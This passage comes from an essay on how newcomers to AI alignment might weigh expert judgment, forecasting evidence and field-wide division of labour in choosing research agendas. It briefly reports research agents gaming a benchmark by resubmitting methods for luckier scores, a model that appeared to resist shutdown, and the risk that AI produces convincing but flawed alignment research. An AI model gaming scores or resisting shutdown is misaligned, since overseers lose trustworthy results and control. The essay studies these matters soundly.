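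This method fails badly for people whose judgment is already poor. Suppose a newcomer is too easily impressed by analogies with evolution. She will think the people who use them are unusually clear-sighted, trust those people on other questions, and end up even more impressed by analogies with evolution. A newcomer who is too easily impressed by smooth curves could go wrong in the same way by following Christiano. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and he finds it frightening because it can trap someone who is neither lazy nor dishonest.

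She might try to escape by letting everybody influence her, whatever she thinks of them. Nguyen discusses computer models by Bert Baumgaertner in which people do exactly this. It helped only in models where confident people were more likely to be right. Otherwise, the most entrenched beliefs won. That is a serious problem in alignment, where some of the best-known people are extremely confident.

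The field also cannot easily appoint a panel to settle its disputes. Someone who agrees with Soares would rank researchers differently from someone who agrees with Christiano, and each would object to the other's choice of panel.

### Testing Soares on physics

Shlegeris judged Soares partly on physics, where Shlegeris felt able to check some of the answers. Nguyen gives an example that supports using someone's judgment in one area as evidence of their judgment in another. A man knows he often fails to notice when a joke is racially insensitive. His friend Jed shows good moral judgment in all the areas the man can assess, so he trusts Jed about race as well and changes his Halloween costume on Jed's advice. This is reasonable because people with good judgment on some moral questions tend to have it on others. The inference from physics to alignment is weaker because the two subjects are much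 less closely related.

Shlegeris's test also doesn't help him choose between people who would all pass it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in five alignment researchers has good judgment about agendas. Of those who have it, 90 per cent would impress Shlegeris on physics, and of those who don't, 40 per cent would. Once Soares has impressed him, the chance that Soares has good judgment about agendas is

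0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 36%

That is well above 20 per cent. But Shlegeris thought Christiano was far smarter than himself too, so Christiano would presumably also have passed. Both men would then be at 36 per cent, and the test wouldn't help Shlegeris choose between them. With these figures, the test is more useful for ruling people out, because someone who failed it would drop to 4 per cent.

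Nanda warns people against making a similar inference about him. When he gives talks on interpretability, people ask whether the field will help with alignment, and he thinks they take his answers far too seriously. He hopes he is good at interpretability research, but he thinks success in research is fairly weak evidence of good judgment on strategic questions, such as whether a whole line of research will matter.

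Nanda's main reason is that strategy gives people little feedback. An interpretability researcher with a wrong idea about a network can find out by running an experiment, but someone with a wrong idea about how AGI will arrive may keep it for years because nothing happens that would change their mind. He thinks some researchers do excellent work when they can keep correcting their ideas with experiments, and much worse work when they can't.

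A weather forecaster's hunch deserves some trust because similar conditions recur and the forecaster soon finds out whether it rained. Nobody has had that kind of practice at choosing alignment agendas. A newcomer should therefore trust a senior researcher's hunch about why an experiment failed much more than that researcher's hunch about which agenda will matter.

Physics has plenty of feedback, so Soares's skill at it doesn't show how well he thinks without any. But Shlegeris was impressed by how Soares worked out ways to approach very general questions, which is closer to strategy than most research skills are. Nanda's examples of skills that matter little for strategy are writing efficient code and iterating quickly on experiments.

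Nanda gives more weight to groundbreaking research, such as Olah's early work on interpretability, especially if someone has done it more than once, since they probably weren't just lucky. Even that is mainly evidence that a person can carry out an ambitious project, and weaker evidence that they can tell which projects will matter once AGI arrives. He suggests asking what evidence there is that someone is good at strategy in particular, and learning many people's views well enough to argue for each of them. His advice is fairly credible because he is telling people to take him less seriously.

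### How far to trust Yudkowsky

Past predictions are one of the few ways to check somebody's strategic judgment. In 2022, Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, used Yudkowsky's past predictions to argue that people were giving Yudkowsky's views on AI risk too much weight. He thought they should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to anyone else who seemed smart and had spent a reasonable amount of time thinking about the subject.

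Some readers objected to his choice of examples, and that choice can easily decide the result. If someone got 30 of 40 predictions right, a critic could accurately list ten failures and an admirer could accurately list 30 successes. It would be fairer to fix a rule in advance, such as counting every prediction about AI from a particular decade, and apply it to other researchers too. Otherwise, people who never predict anything bold will look more reliable than people who do, because nobody can find a mistake to hold against them. Several failures that follow from one wrong assumption should count as closer to one failure. Fame makes a record look better than it is, since newcomers may have heard of someone only because of a few striking successes.

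Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was systematically overconfident. But he thought very few people have a coherent worldview, so he would still give Yudkowsky's significant weight after correcting for overconfidence. He also thought even large overconfidence would change most decisions less than people expected.

His example was an imaginary organisation that would try to fix Yudkowsky's health problems so that he could do more research. Ngo claimed that its value depends mainly on whether a few claims behind that research are true, and supposed that Yudkowsky gives them a 90 per cent chance while he himself gives them 10 per cent. A funder who deferred completely to Yudkowsky would then value the organisation nine times as highly as one who deferred completely to Ngo. But nobody was proposing complete deference. Ngo instead supposed that Yudkowsky is twice as confident as he should be, that he gets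 30 per cent of the funder's deference, and that everyone else agrees with Ngo. The chance that the claims are true is then

0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205

compared with about 0.1 for a funder who gives Yudkowsky no special weight. The organisation looks about twice as valuable, which will seldom change a funding decision. Without the correction for overconfidence, the chance would be 0.34, so halving Yudkowsky's confidence changes the answer by a factor of only 1.7.

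### Twice as valuable, or a thousand times?

The researcher arguing with Ngo thought that something had clearly gone wrong. Two people might compare a charity that treats children for worms with one that gives money to the poor. If one thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the advocates of deworming are right, and the other thinks 50 per cent, then by Ngo's method their estimates of deworming's value can differ by a factor of only 1.4. In practice, people disagree about how much good something does as well as whether it works, and those disagreements can be enormous.

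One researcher had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky thought he could cut the risk from AI by perhaps 10 percentage points if he had more energy and better project management, and that the rest of the field could cut it by no more than 0.01 percentage points. That would make helping Yudkowsky at least 1,000 times as important as all other alignment research. The researcher thought it was 10 to 100 times less important than all that other research, so the two estimates differ by a factor of at least 10,000. Ngo doubted that Yudkowsky had ever claimed so much.

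Much of the dispute depends on the funder's starting opinion of Yudkowsky's claims. The next table repeats Ngo's calculation for different starting opinions. In each row, everyone else starts with the same opinion as the funder.

| Starting estimate | After giving Yudkowsky 30% of the weight | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 27.5% | 1.4 times |
| 10% | 20.5% | 2 times |
| 1% | 14.2% | 14 times |
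| 0.1% | 13.6% | 136 times |

Deference made little difference to Ngo's answer because he already took Yudkowsky's claims fairly seriously. On reflection, he raised his own estimate to 15 or 20 per cent. For a funder who thought the claims were almost certainly false, the same amount of deference would change the organisation's estimated value more than a hundredfold.

Deference has a much smaller effect on things that a person already values. The researcher pointed out that if AI is 99.99 per cent likely to kill everyone, preventing other catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics, matters in only one world in 10,000. He put the chance of disaster from AI below 50 per cent, so to him it mattered in more than half of them. That is a huge difference between two people. But a funder who starts at exactly one half and gives the pessimist 30 per cent of the weight ends up at

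0.3 × 0.0001 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35

and so lowers the value of preventing pandemics by only 30 per cent. If nobody thinks an option is harmful, giving one person 30 per cent of the weight can never lower its value by more than that, but it can make a seemingly hopeless option look very good.

If a newcomer averages opinions in this way, her level of trust in Yudkowsky therefore matters most when she is considering an agenda that only he and a few others think is worthwhile. If she already finds interpretability promising, his doubts will hardly change her mind unless she defers to him almost completely. But she should examine his record closely before working on an unusual piece of theory only because he recommends it.

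Ngo later clarified that he would rather divide the money between advisers, in proportion to the weight each deserves, than average their opinions. The other researcher found this reasonable and agreed that most of his own calculations didn't apply to it. But he thought the weights still mattered a lot, because lowering an adviser's weight from 50 to 30 per cent moves a fifth of the budget, and Garfinkel's argument was about the weights.

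Ngo also doubted that predictions are the best thing to check. He imagined a version of the futurist Ray Kurzweil who correctly foresees that computing power will drive progress in AI, but who also believes that nobody can affect the future. This Kurzweil would have an excellent record of predictions but might have no idea which policies make a difference. The other researcher replied that past advice is much harder to check. Ngo was happy for people to use predictions as long as they remember that accurate beliefs are only a rough guide to good advice.

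## How well researchers predict which work will prove useful

Whether a newcomer relies on Soares's judgment or her own, she is relying on a prediction about research. Someone who recommends an agenda may expect its experiments to work, other researchers to value its papers, or the work to make advanced AI safer. A few studies have measured how well experts predict experimental results and how much they agree about the quality of papers. Nobody has tested how well experts predict which agendas will make advanced AI safer, because we don't know yet which ones have.

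### Picking the better of two methods

AI researchers run many experiments and soon see the results, so their hunches about experiments should be among their most accurate. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, using pairs of methods from published papers. Both methods in each pair were for the same task, such as getting a language model to ignore its safety training. Experts had to say which method had done better on a set of benchmarks (standard tests with a numerical score).

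The study had 25 experts, five for each of five topics, one of which was alignment. About two-thirds had published on their topic. Five experts judged each of 45 pairs, spending nine minutes on average per prediction. Their majority vote was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9 per cent), about what chance would give.

The best expert on each topic did better, with 60 per cent right overall, but Wen and colleagues picked those experts after seeing the answers. If five people guessed on nine pairs by tossing coins, the best of them would get about 69 per cent right on average. The 60 per cent result is therefore not evidence that each topic had one expert worth listening to.

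The experts also agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict. They sided with their group's majority 75 per cent of the time, but five people tossing coins would do so 69 per cent of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

This result may understate how well experts can predict. Forty-five pairs is a small sample, and a group that is right 60 per cent of the time in the long run would do this badly about one time in twelve. Nine minutes is also much less time than a researcher would spend before starting a project. The pairs were unusually hard, too. Wen and colleagues trained an AI system on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search for related papers. It got 77 per cent right on the full set of 1,585 test pairs, but only 64 per cent on the 45 that the experts judged.

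The system's score suggests that a forecaster could have found some pattern in the pairs. The experts erred partly by favoring mathematical methods, often picking the more mathematical of a pair when it had done worse. A newcomer choosing between two designs for a lie detector should therefore give little weight to a senior colleague's quick guess, especially if she can try both.

### Rating ideas before and after the work

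Experts might do better if they rated each idea as a whole instead of having to pick a winner. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared experts' ratings of 43 research ideas before and after someone had carried them out. People wrote 19 of the ideas and an AI wrote 24, all for new ways of prompting language models. Each of 43 researchers received one idea at random, spent about 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. New reviewers then rated the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

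| Average rating out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI's ideas looked better than the human ideas as proposals, but they lost that entire lead once they were carried out. The human ideas ended slightly ahead, though the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

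The human ideas mostly kept their average ratings, but that doesn't show that experts can judge human ideas in advance, because an average can stay the same while some ideas turn out much better than expected and others much worse. The correlation between an idea's ratings before and after, which would be 1 for perfect foresight and 0 for none, was only 0.16 for the overall ratings of human ideas and 0.02 for their effectiveness ratings. With 19 ideas, these figures are very imprecise, and the true overall correlation could plausibly be as high as about 0.6.

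Reviewers of a proposal tended to assume that it would work. One wrote that successful experiments would make a solid paper for any conference, and added that the method might well be useless. Reviewers of the finished papers could see when a method was expensive to run, did no better than a simple prompt, or had beaten only weak competitors. Some ideas also changed between proposal and paper. For example, six of the AI's ideas lost a planned evaluation by human judges, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

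A newcomer reading about a proposed agenda is in much the same position as the first reviewers. A good theory of change describes what will happen if each step succeeds, and she may find it so interesting that she forgets to ask how likely each step is. However, the study tested prompting ideas, which take a few months to try, so it can't show how well experts judge a ten-year programme.

### Two committees, one paper

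Researchers often disagree about how good a piece of work is, even after it is finished. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent a tenth of its 2021 submissions to two separate committees without telling either about the other. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reported the outcomes for the 882 papers still under consideration when the first reviews came back.

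The committees disagreed on 23 per cent of the papers. If they had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on about 35 per cent. They agreed on most papers mainly because both committees rejected most of them. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6 per cent of the time. A smaller experiment at the 2014 conference gave almost the same result.

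The committees agreed even less about the very best work. One picked 29 of these papers for a talk or other special attention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. A prize-winning paper is therefore weaker evidence for an agenda than a newcomer might think. A long series of accepted papers is better evidence, since luck should even out.

Many of the disagreements were mild. When the organisers asked about papers on which the committees had split, senior reviewers answered 48 per cent of the time that the paper could have gone either way. Authors were no better at judging their own work. The typical author gave their paper a 70 per cent chance of acceptance, but about 26 per cent of papers were accepted. Co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about the order roughly a third of the time.

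This noise also limits what Si and colleagues could have found. When two committees scored the same finished NeurIPS papers, their scores had a correlation of only 0.59, so even someone who could foresee every experimental result would struggle to predict reviewers' scores.

A conference committee also doesn't judge whether the work will prove useful, which is what matters most to a newcomer. It may rightly accept an excellent paper about a safety method that will stop working on more capable systems.

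### One attempt against 150

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study that let AI systems try many methods and keep the best. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and the leaking of private information. (Chen and Wen had also worked on the study of paired methods.)

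Five agents worked on each fault at once. They read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw the score, and tried again for up to two days. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that goes from 40 to 70 on a benchmark with a maximum of 100 has closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks for each fault so that a method scored zero if it failed to improve any one of them. They also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

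For comparison, they paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults. The researchers had 2.5 years' experience on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours and submitted 30 ideas. The best automated method beat the best human idea for all seven faults, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. For three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's abilities.

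The human researchers had to submit an idea without seeing any results, so they couldn't fix even an obvious problem, while the agents tested about 150 methods for each fault and learned from every score. Anthropic says it views the result less as a direct comparison than as evidence for dividing the work, with Claude finding promising methods and people refining them.

Taking the best of 150 scores also exaggerates how good the winner is. For example, if all 150 methods were equally good and luck typically moved each score by three points (both invented assumptions), the highest score would be about eight points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and add that stronger human researchers might have produced better ideas. But the winning methods beat the untrained models on a benchmark the agents had never seen, so luck doesn't explain all of the improvement.

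Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, while six human researchers closed 20 per cent. But the human figure is an average across the six people's ideas, and Claude's best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human idea.

Another part of the study is better evidence on whether expert guidance helps. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents in another 30 choose their own direction. Both sets did about equally well, and Chen and colleagues suggest that current AI agents may not need direction from experienced people. But the agents in every run had read the same published work by human researchers and could drop an idea that wasn't working. The starting idea probably doesn't matter much when someone can test 150 methods in two days.

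A person choosing an agenda may get to try three or four in a career, so the starting point matters a great deal more.

### Work that nobody can score

Each of these studies needed something to check the experts against, such as a benchmark score or a second committee. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes smaller AI models trained on examples from public leaderboards to predict which of two ideas will perform better. That approach can't compare Christiano's agenda with Soares's, because no leaderboard ranks agendas by how much they reduce the risk from AI.

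A good benchmark score may not mean much. When the agents in the August 2026 study worked to improve their scores on a single benchmark, their gains didn't carry over to others. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a luckier score. Chen and colleagues could catch this because they had rules and a record of each agent's actions. They say their results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

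Carlsmith separates alignment research by how people can evaluate it. Work that raises a number is the easiest to judge. What he calls empirical alignment research is the next easiest, and he thinks it is like ordinary science, where people have a good record of telling good work from bad. Conceptual research is the hardest, because often people can test it only by thinking about it. Mathematical proof can help, but only with precisely stated claims.

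The lie detector for language models raises questions of all these sorts:

| Question about the detector | How to check the answer |
| --- | --- |
| Does it catch more lies than the previous one? | Compare their scores on a benchmark |
| Does it work on a new model that its makers didn't train it on? | Run an experiment that other teams can repeat |
| Would it work on an AI that had taken a sharp left turn? | Think and argue |

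Soares and Christiano disagree mostly about questions like the last one.

Carlsmith, writing about whether AI systems could take over alignment research, points out that people already disagree about which existing work is good. When a piece of research is hard to judge, he suggests also looking at the process that produced it. There is often good evidence that a human researcher is honestly trying to get the right answer. Looking at the process helps a newcomer reject careless or dishonest work, but it doesn't help her choose between Soares and Christiano.

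Researchers who can't check their conclusions may also become confident for bad reasons. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI systems could produce convincing alignment research with serious errors that neither people nor other AIs notice. Developers would then wrongly believe that they had aligned the next system. The paper is about research by AI, but people can also write convincing arguments with errors that nobody notices.

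Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that work on the easier questions will help with the harder ones, because researchers can use experiments to test better ways of evaluating research. If he is right, an unsure newcomer has an extra reason to prefer experimental agendas. That reason is much weaker if she expects a sudden jump in capabilities, because the better evaluation methods might come too late.

Even if it eventually became clear whether each agenda was useful, finding out who was good at choosing them would take a long time. Distinguishing someone who is right 60 per cent of the time from someone who is guessing takes about 150 predictions. The earlier calculations about expert votes assumed that each judge was right 60 per cent of the time. Nobody has shown this of anyone who recommends alignment agendas, and if the judges are only guessing, a two-to-one vote is no evidence that the majority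 is right. For now, people can only look at what became of particular agendas.

### MIRI's research after 2017

Shlegeris joined MIRI to help with research that began in 2017. At the end of 2020, MIRI announced that progress had been slow and that its leaders were looking for more promising approaches. It later moved most of its effort into policy and public communication because it had come to think that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. By mid-2021, Shlegeris was doing experimental alignment research at Redwood Research.

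Shlegeris had relied on Soares to judge whether the research was promising, and Soares was among those who lost confidence in it. Someone who defers to an expert can leave when the expert changes his mind, but usually not much sooner. Shlegeris had some warning of his own, since he had moved towards Christiano's worldview most of a year before MIRI's announcement. But his general outlook had changed without his predicting that MIRI's research in particular would stall.

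Soares and Yudkowsky, the two authorities who had outvoted Christiano, had backed the same programme, and it disappointed them both. Their agreement therefore offered little protection against a shared mistake.

The result doesn't clearly show that Christiano was right. MIRI had always said that alignment was extremely difficult, and a failed attempt to solve it is roughly what someone with that view should expect. Its leaders became more pessimistic and didn't adopt Christiano's hopes for gradual progress. Shlegeris had given only a 50 per cent chance that his research was the good kind, so the result shouldn't have surprised him much. Because MIRI kept much of the work private, outsiders can't easily tell whether the ideas were wrong or just needed more time.

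### From full understanding to useful tools

Interpretability research has gone better, though its researchers have also had to lower their hopes. Nanda described his change of mind to 80,000 Hours in July 2025. When he entered the field four or five years earlier, Olah's work had shown that some parts of an image-recognition network responded to curves and another to anything connected with Donald Trump. Nanda then took a small network that had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, and worked out exactly how it got its answers. The network used a method based on trigonometry that nobody had taught it.

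Results like these made him think researchers might eventually understand everything important that happens inside a model. He thought this effort had a good chance of failing, but that success would matter enough to justify trying.

By 2025 he no longer saw a realistic way to get there. Models had turned out too messy, and he didn't expect anyone to understand one well enough to guarantee that it wasn't deceiving people. He had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal to seeing a high chance that it would be a "medium big deal". According to Wiblin's summary, the new position is that interpretability is one useful tool among many.

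The field's biggest bet had been on sparse autoencoders, which are meant to split a network's activity into separate concepts that people can recognise. They had some successes, including an experiment at Anthropic in which several teams tried to find a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model, and a team with this tool won easily. But they fell short of what people had hoped. Nanda and his colleagues found that probes, a much older and simpler technique, were better at detecting harmful requests. A probe is a statistical test for whether a network's internal numbers contain a particular piece of information.

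Nanda has also been wrong about smaller things. When a model seemed to resist being shut down, he thought it might be real self-preservation, while his manager thought it was boring. A colleague read the model's written reasoning and found that it was mostly trying to finish its task. Once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more, the resistance disappeared. A few simple experiments were enough to show that his manager was right, whereas Nanda changed his mind about full understanding only after years of work by a whole field.

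Someone who had joined the field on Nanda's or Olah's recommendation would still be doing work that Nanda thinks is valuable, but the reason for doing it has changed. If she remembered only that experts thought interpretability was promising, she might not notice the change. She could go on trying to explain every part of a network when Nanda now cares more about tools that take few resources and catch most problems. The newcomer with the lie detector is better placed, because her project never depended on understanding a whole model, and a probe may be a good way to build the detector.

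A newcomer who chose interpretability for Hubinger's reason, that only interpretability could rule out deception, should be more worried, because Nanda now thinks that nothing, including interpretability, will provide such a guarantee. Hubinger may disagree, but she would know to ask him about that claim.

The change does little to settle the argument between Soares and Christiano, because neither had expected interpretability to achieve everything its supporters hoped for.

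Nanda still thinks it was right to find out how far the ambitious version could go, and its failure doesn't prove him wrong. A project with a one in ten chance of success can be worth trying, even though it will probably fail. To know whether he had judged the odds well, one would have to see how many of his other long shots succeeded.

The same problem makes it hard to generalise from these two histories, which are known because the researchers were prominent and said publicly that they had changed their minds. Other agendas may have gone as planned, or failed without their leaders admitting it. If experts were right about 70 per cent of agendas, two chosen at random would both disappoint 9 per cent of the time, but choosing two because they had disappointed would guarantee that result. We also don't know what Shlegeris would have achieved with Christiano in those years.

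Both judgments were also about progress rather than risk. MIRI's leaders decided that their research wasn't getting far enough, and Nanda decided that full understanding was out of reach, but neither could measure how much safer the work had made anyone. Even these more modest judgments took MIRI's leaders about three years and Nanda four or five. A newcomer who expects AGI sooner than that may have to choose an agenda knowing that she won't find out in time whether the people she trusted were right.

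## What individual choices do to the field

If the whole field had joined MIRI's research programme in 2017, it might have had no time left to try another agenda after the programme stalled. So a newcomer may do more good on an agenda that hardly anybody is trying than on the one most likely to be right, even if she could identify the likeliest one by deferring or by reasoning well.

### Four people and two agendas

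In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can work out the structure from X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models from toy parts. They all agree that X-rays give any one chemist the better chance, so they all use X-rays. But only model-building would have worked on this molecule, so they never find its structure.

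Suppose, with invented numbers, that four researchers can choose between two alignment agendas. There is a 60 per cent chance that agenda A is right, a 30 per cent chance that B is, and a 10 per cent chance that neither is. If an agenda is right, each person working on it has an independent 50 per cent chance of success, so n people succeed with probability 1 − 0.5ⁿ. If all four work on A, the field's chance of success is

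0.6 × (1 − 0.5⁴) = 56%

If three work on A and one on B, it is

0.6 × (1 − 0.5³) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = 67.5%

The fourth person on A makes a difference only if A is right and the other three all fail, so they add less than 4 percentage points, compared with 15 for the first person on B.

Kitcher's historical examples include continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no available force could move continents, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept working on the idea. Even if the geophysicists' arguments made du Toit's choice irrational, Kitcher thinks it benefited geology.

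Researchers can divide the work this way without believing anything false. Someone working on B can think that A is more likely to be right, as Fleisher's entomologist does about her rival theories. But this makes sense only because other people are working on A, and a researcher with no colleagues should choose A.

By the same calculation, the disagreement between Soares and Christiano looks less serious for the field than for a newcomer. Suppose 30 researchers each have a 10 per cent chance of success if their agenda is right. Someone who thinks A is twice as likely to be right as B should want 18 people on A and 12 on B, and someone who thinks B is twice as likely should want the reverse. They disagree about where six of the 30 should work, although they would send a lone researcher to different agendas.

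Kitcher also argues for dividing the work because giving two rival theories a fair try can show which one is true. Suppose one theory has a 55 per cent chance of being true and the other 45. If everyone develops the first, they gain 1 if it's true and lose 1 if it's false, which averages 0.1. If they split up, suppose they have a 50 per cent chance of settling the dispute, and settling it is worth 0.5, half as much as if everyone had worked on the true theory from the start. That averages 0.25. But Kitcher assumes that a false theory can never overcome all its problems, which he admits is very optimistic. In alignment, a mistaken agenda can keep producing good papers, so even a fair trial of two agendas might not show which is right.

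### What would move someone to B

In Kitcher's account, ambition can lead people to choose the less crowded agenda. Suppose that whoever solves the problem wins a prize, and that everyone on the successful agenda is equally likely to win it. Each person's chance of winning is then their agenda's chance of success divided by the number of people working on it.

| People on A | People on B | Field succeeds | Each person on A wins | Each person on B wins |
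| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0 | 56% | 14.1% | – |
| 3 | 1 | 67.5% | 17.5% | 15% |
| 2 | 2 | 67.5% | 22.5% | 11.3% |

When all four people are on A, anyone who moves to B raises their chance of winning the prize from 14.1 to 15 per cent, so one person moves. After that, nobody gains by moving. A second person who left A would drop from 17.5 to 11.3 per cent, and the person on B would drop from 15 to 14.1 per cent by returning. Four people who care only about the prize therefore reach one of the two best splits. If each picked the likelier agenda instead, all four would end up on A.

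This only just works. If B had a 28 per cent chance of being right instead of 30, anyone who moved to B would have a 14 per cent chance of the prize, slightly less than if they stayed. So nobody would move, although the field would still gain about 10 percentage points if someone did.

Under science's priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets the credit, and people who were close behind get none. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Michael Strevens (2003) thinks this rule spreads researchers out efficiently when a second success adds little to the first, as is usually the case in science. A researcher who joins a crowded programme will probably be beaten to the discovery, so a less promising programme with fewer rivals may look better. *Herding and the quest for credit* (Strevens 2013) examines ways in which the rule might fail to spread researchers out efficiently.

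Other philosophers have doubted how far such models apply. In *Robustness and idealization in models of cognitive labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) relaxed some of Kitcher's and Strevens's assumptions in simulations and found that the results didn't hold up, and under some conditions were the opposite of the original ones.

Kitcher also assumes that people can recognise and reward a correct answer, but nobody can yet show that they have made superintelligence safe. Alignment researchers instead earn credit through papers, citations and jobs, and a popular agenda may offer more of all three, so ambition could make the crowding worse.

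Many people in alignment mainly want to reduce the risk, so they could ignore the prize and ask how much one more person would add to each agenda. Kitcher calls scientists who would do this altruistically rational. One of the four would then move to B to add 15 points instead of 4. But if all four made the same calculation at the same time, they would all move, and the field's chance of success would fall to 28 per cent. To avoid this, they have to tell each other what they plan to do or move one at a time.

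A researcher who switches agendas alone may also achieve nothing, because some research needs several people to make progress. Suppose there are 12 researchers, and an agenda has no chance with fewer than three people but reaches its full chance with three. If everyone works on agenda A, each has a 5 per cent chance of the prize. One person who moves to agenda B has no chance, but three who move together have a 10 per cent chance each, and the field's chance of success rises from 60 to 90 per cent. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory head who can take a whole group along. This is a reason to let some people defer to a research leader, since a new agenda may never start if every team member has to be convinced separately.

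### How one opinion becomes four

People can also crowd onto an agenda through an information cascade, in which they misread each other's choices as independent evidence. In an example with his own Alice and Bob, Nanda works on something because Alice thinks it matters. Bob is a bit sceptical of Alice alone, but he sees that both Alice and Nanda believe in it, so he joins them and works even harder. Charlie then sees three people who believe in it.

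To see how badly deference can go wrong, suppose agendas A and B start out equally likely to be right, and anyone who investigates reaches the right answer 60 per cent of the time. Alice investigates and favours A. Nanda copies her without investigating. Bob and Charlie each investigate and privately favour B, but both treat every earlier choice as an independent opinion.

| Person | Own evidence favours | People already on A | Chance they give A | What everyone's evidence so far supports |
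| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice | A | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| Nanda | Has none | 1 | 60% | 60% |
| Bob | B | 2 | 60% | 50% |
| Charlie | B | 3 | 69% | 40% |

All four end up working on A, and the last to join is the most confident. Yet two of the three people who looked into the question favoured B. If they had pooled what they knew, they would have put the chance that A is right at 40 per cent.

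Nanda's remedy, much like Lewis's, is to keep his own judgment separate from his all-things-considered view. If Nanda told Bob that he was only following Alice, Bob would count one opinion for A instead of two. If Bob then told Charlie that he had joined despite his own evidence, Charlie could count that evidence too. They could all still defer when choosing a job, but they would have to admit it.

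Even people who never double-count can get caught in a cascade. If the first two people look into the question and choose A, a third who finds evidence for B is outvoted two to one and sensibly joins them. Others can't tell from this choice what the third person found, so the fourth is in the same position, and so is everyone after that. Even when 50 people work on A, their agreement is no stronger evidence than the first two opinions. If each person's own judgment is right 60 per cent of the time, those two opinions make A 69 per cent likely to be right, and the first two people will both be wrong 16 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4).

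Independent opinions also help by spreading researchers across agendas. The four researchers in the earlier example, who give A a 60 per cent chance and B 30, might choose in different ways.

| How the four choose | Field succeeds |
| --- | --- |
| All defer to the same expert, who picks A | 56% |
| Each tosses a coin | 62% |
| Each follows their own view, which favours A two times in three | 64% |
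| They agree to put three on A and one on B | 67.5% |

Even choosing agendas by coin toss would serve the field better than everyone choosing the one more likely to succeed. One newcomer, half joking, considered rolling a die to decide whose AGI forecast to plan a career around, but soon rejected the idea as naive. Though it is a naive way to form beliefs, a hundred newcomers who each rolled a die would at least not all prepare for the same future. They would do better still if they knew how many people were already working on each agenda.

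### Whether researchers should hear less from each other

If agreement spreads too easily, perhaps researchers should talk less. Kevin Zollman studied this with a computer model in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2009). Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) explain the idea using the example of doctors who know that an old drug works half the time but don't know whether a new one works slightly more or slightly less often.

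Each simulated doctor starts with a random opinion about the new drug, and in each round:

1. She gives all her patients the drug she thinks is better.
2. She looks at her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with.
3. She uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to update her opinion.

Patients on the old drug provide no information about the new one. If every doctor hears about the same unlucky run of results with the new drug, they may all go back to the old one, and nobody will find out that the new drug was better. If the doctors form a ring and each hears only from two neighbours, news of the bad results spreads slowly, and a few doctors usually keep testing the new drug. Zollman found that such groups took longer to agree but were more often right.

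He also found that stubbornness can have the same effect, because doctors who start with extreme opinions are slower to abandon the new drug. But if they are stubborn and also hear little from each other, they may never agree, and their disagreement is useful only if it eventually ends.

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations with many more settings and found that hearing from fewer doctors usually didn't help. In Zollman's version, the new drug works 50.1 per cent of the time, barely better than the old one. With ten doctors who each treat 1,000 patients a round, the ring's advantage shrinks to under 2 percentage points if the new drug works 51 per cent of the time, and disappears at 52.5 per cent. Larger groups also gain little from the ring. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original drug, the ring was always right and the fully connected group was right 99.1 per cent of the time,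 but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group.

Hearing less from other researchers helps only when there are few researchers, little data and options that are almost equally good. Alignment arguably fits that description, since evidence is scarce and it is very hard to tell which agendas are better. But the doctors learn something about which drug is better from every patient who takes the new one. An interpretability team can have a very good year without learning whether its tools would still work after Soares's sharp left turn, and hearing less from other teams would not help with that. This approach also takes a hundred times as long, which should worry anyone who expects AGI soon.

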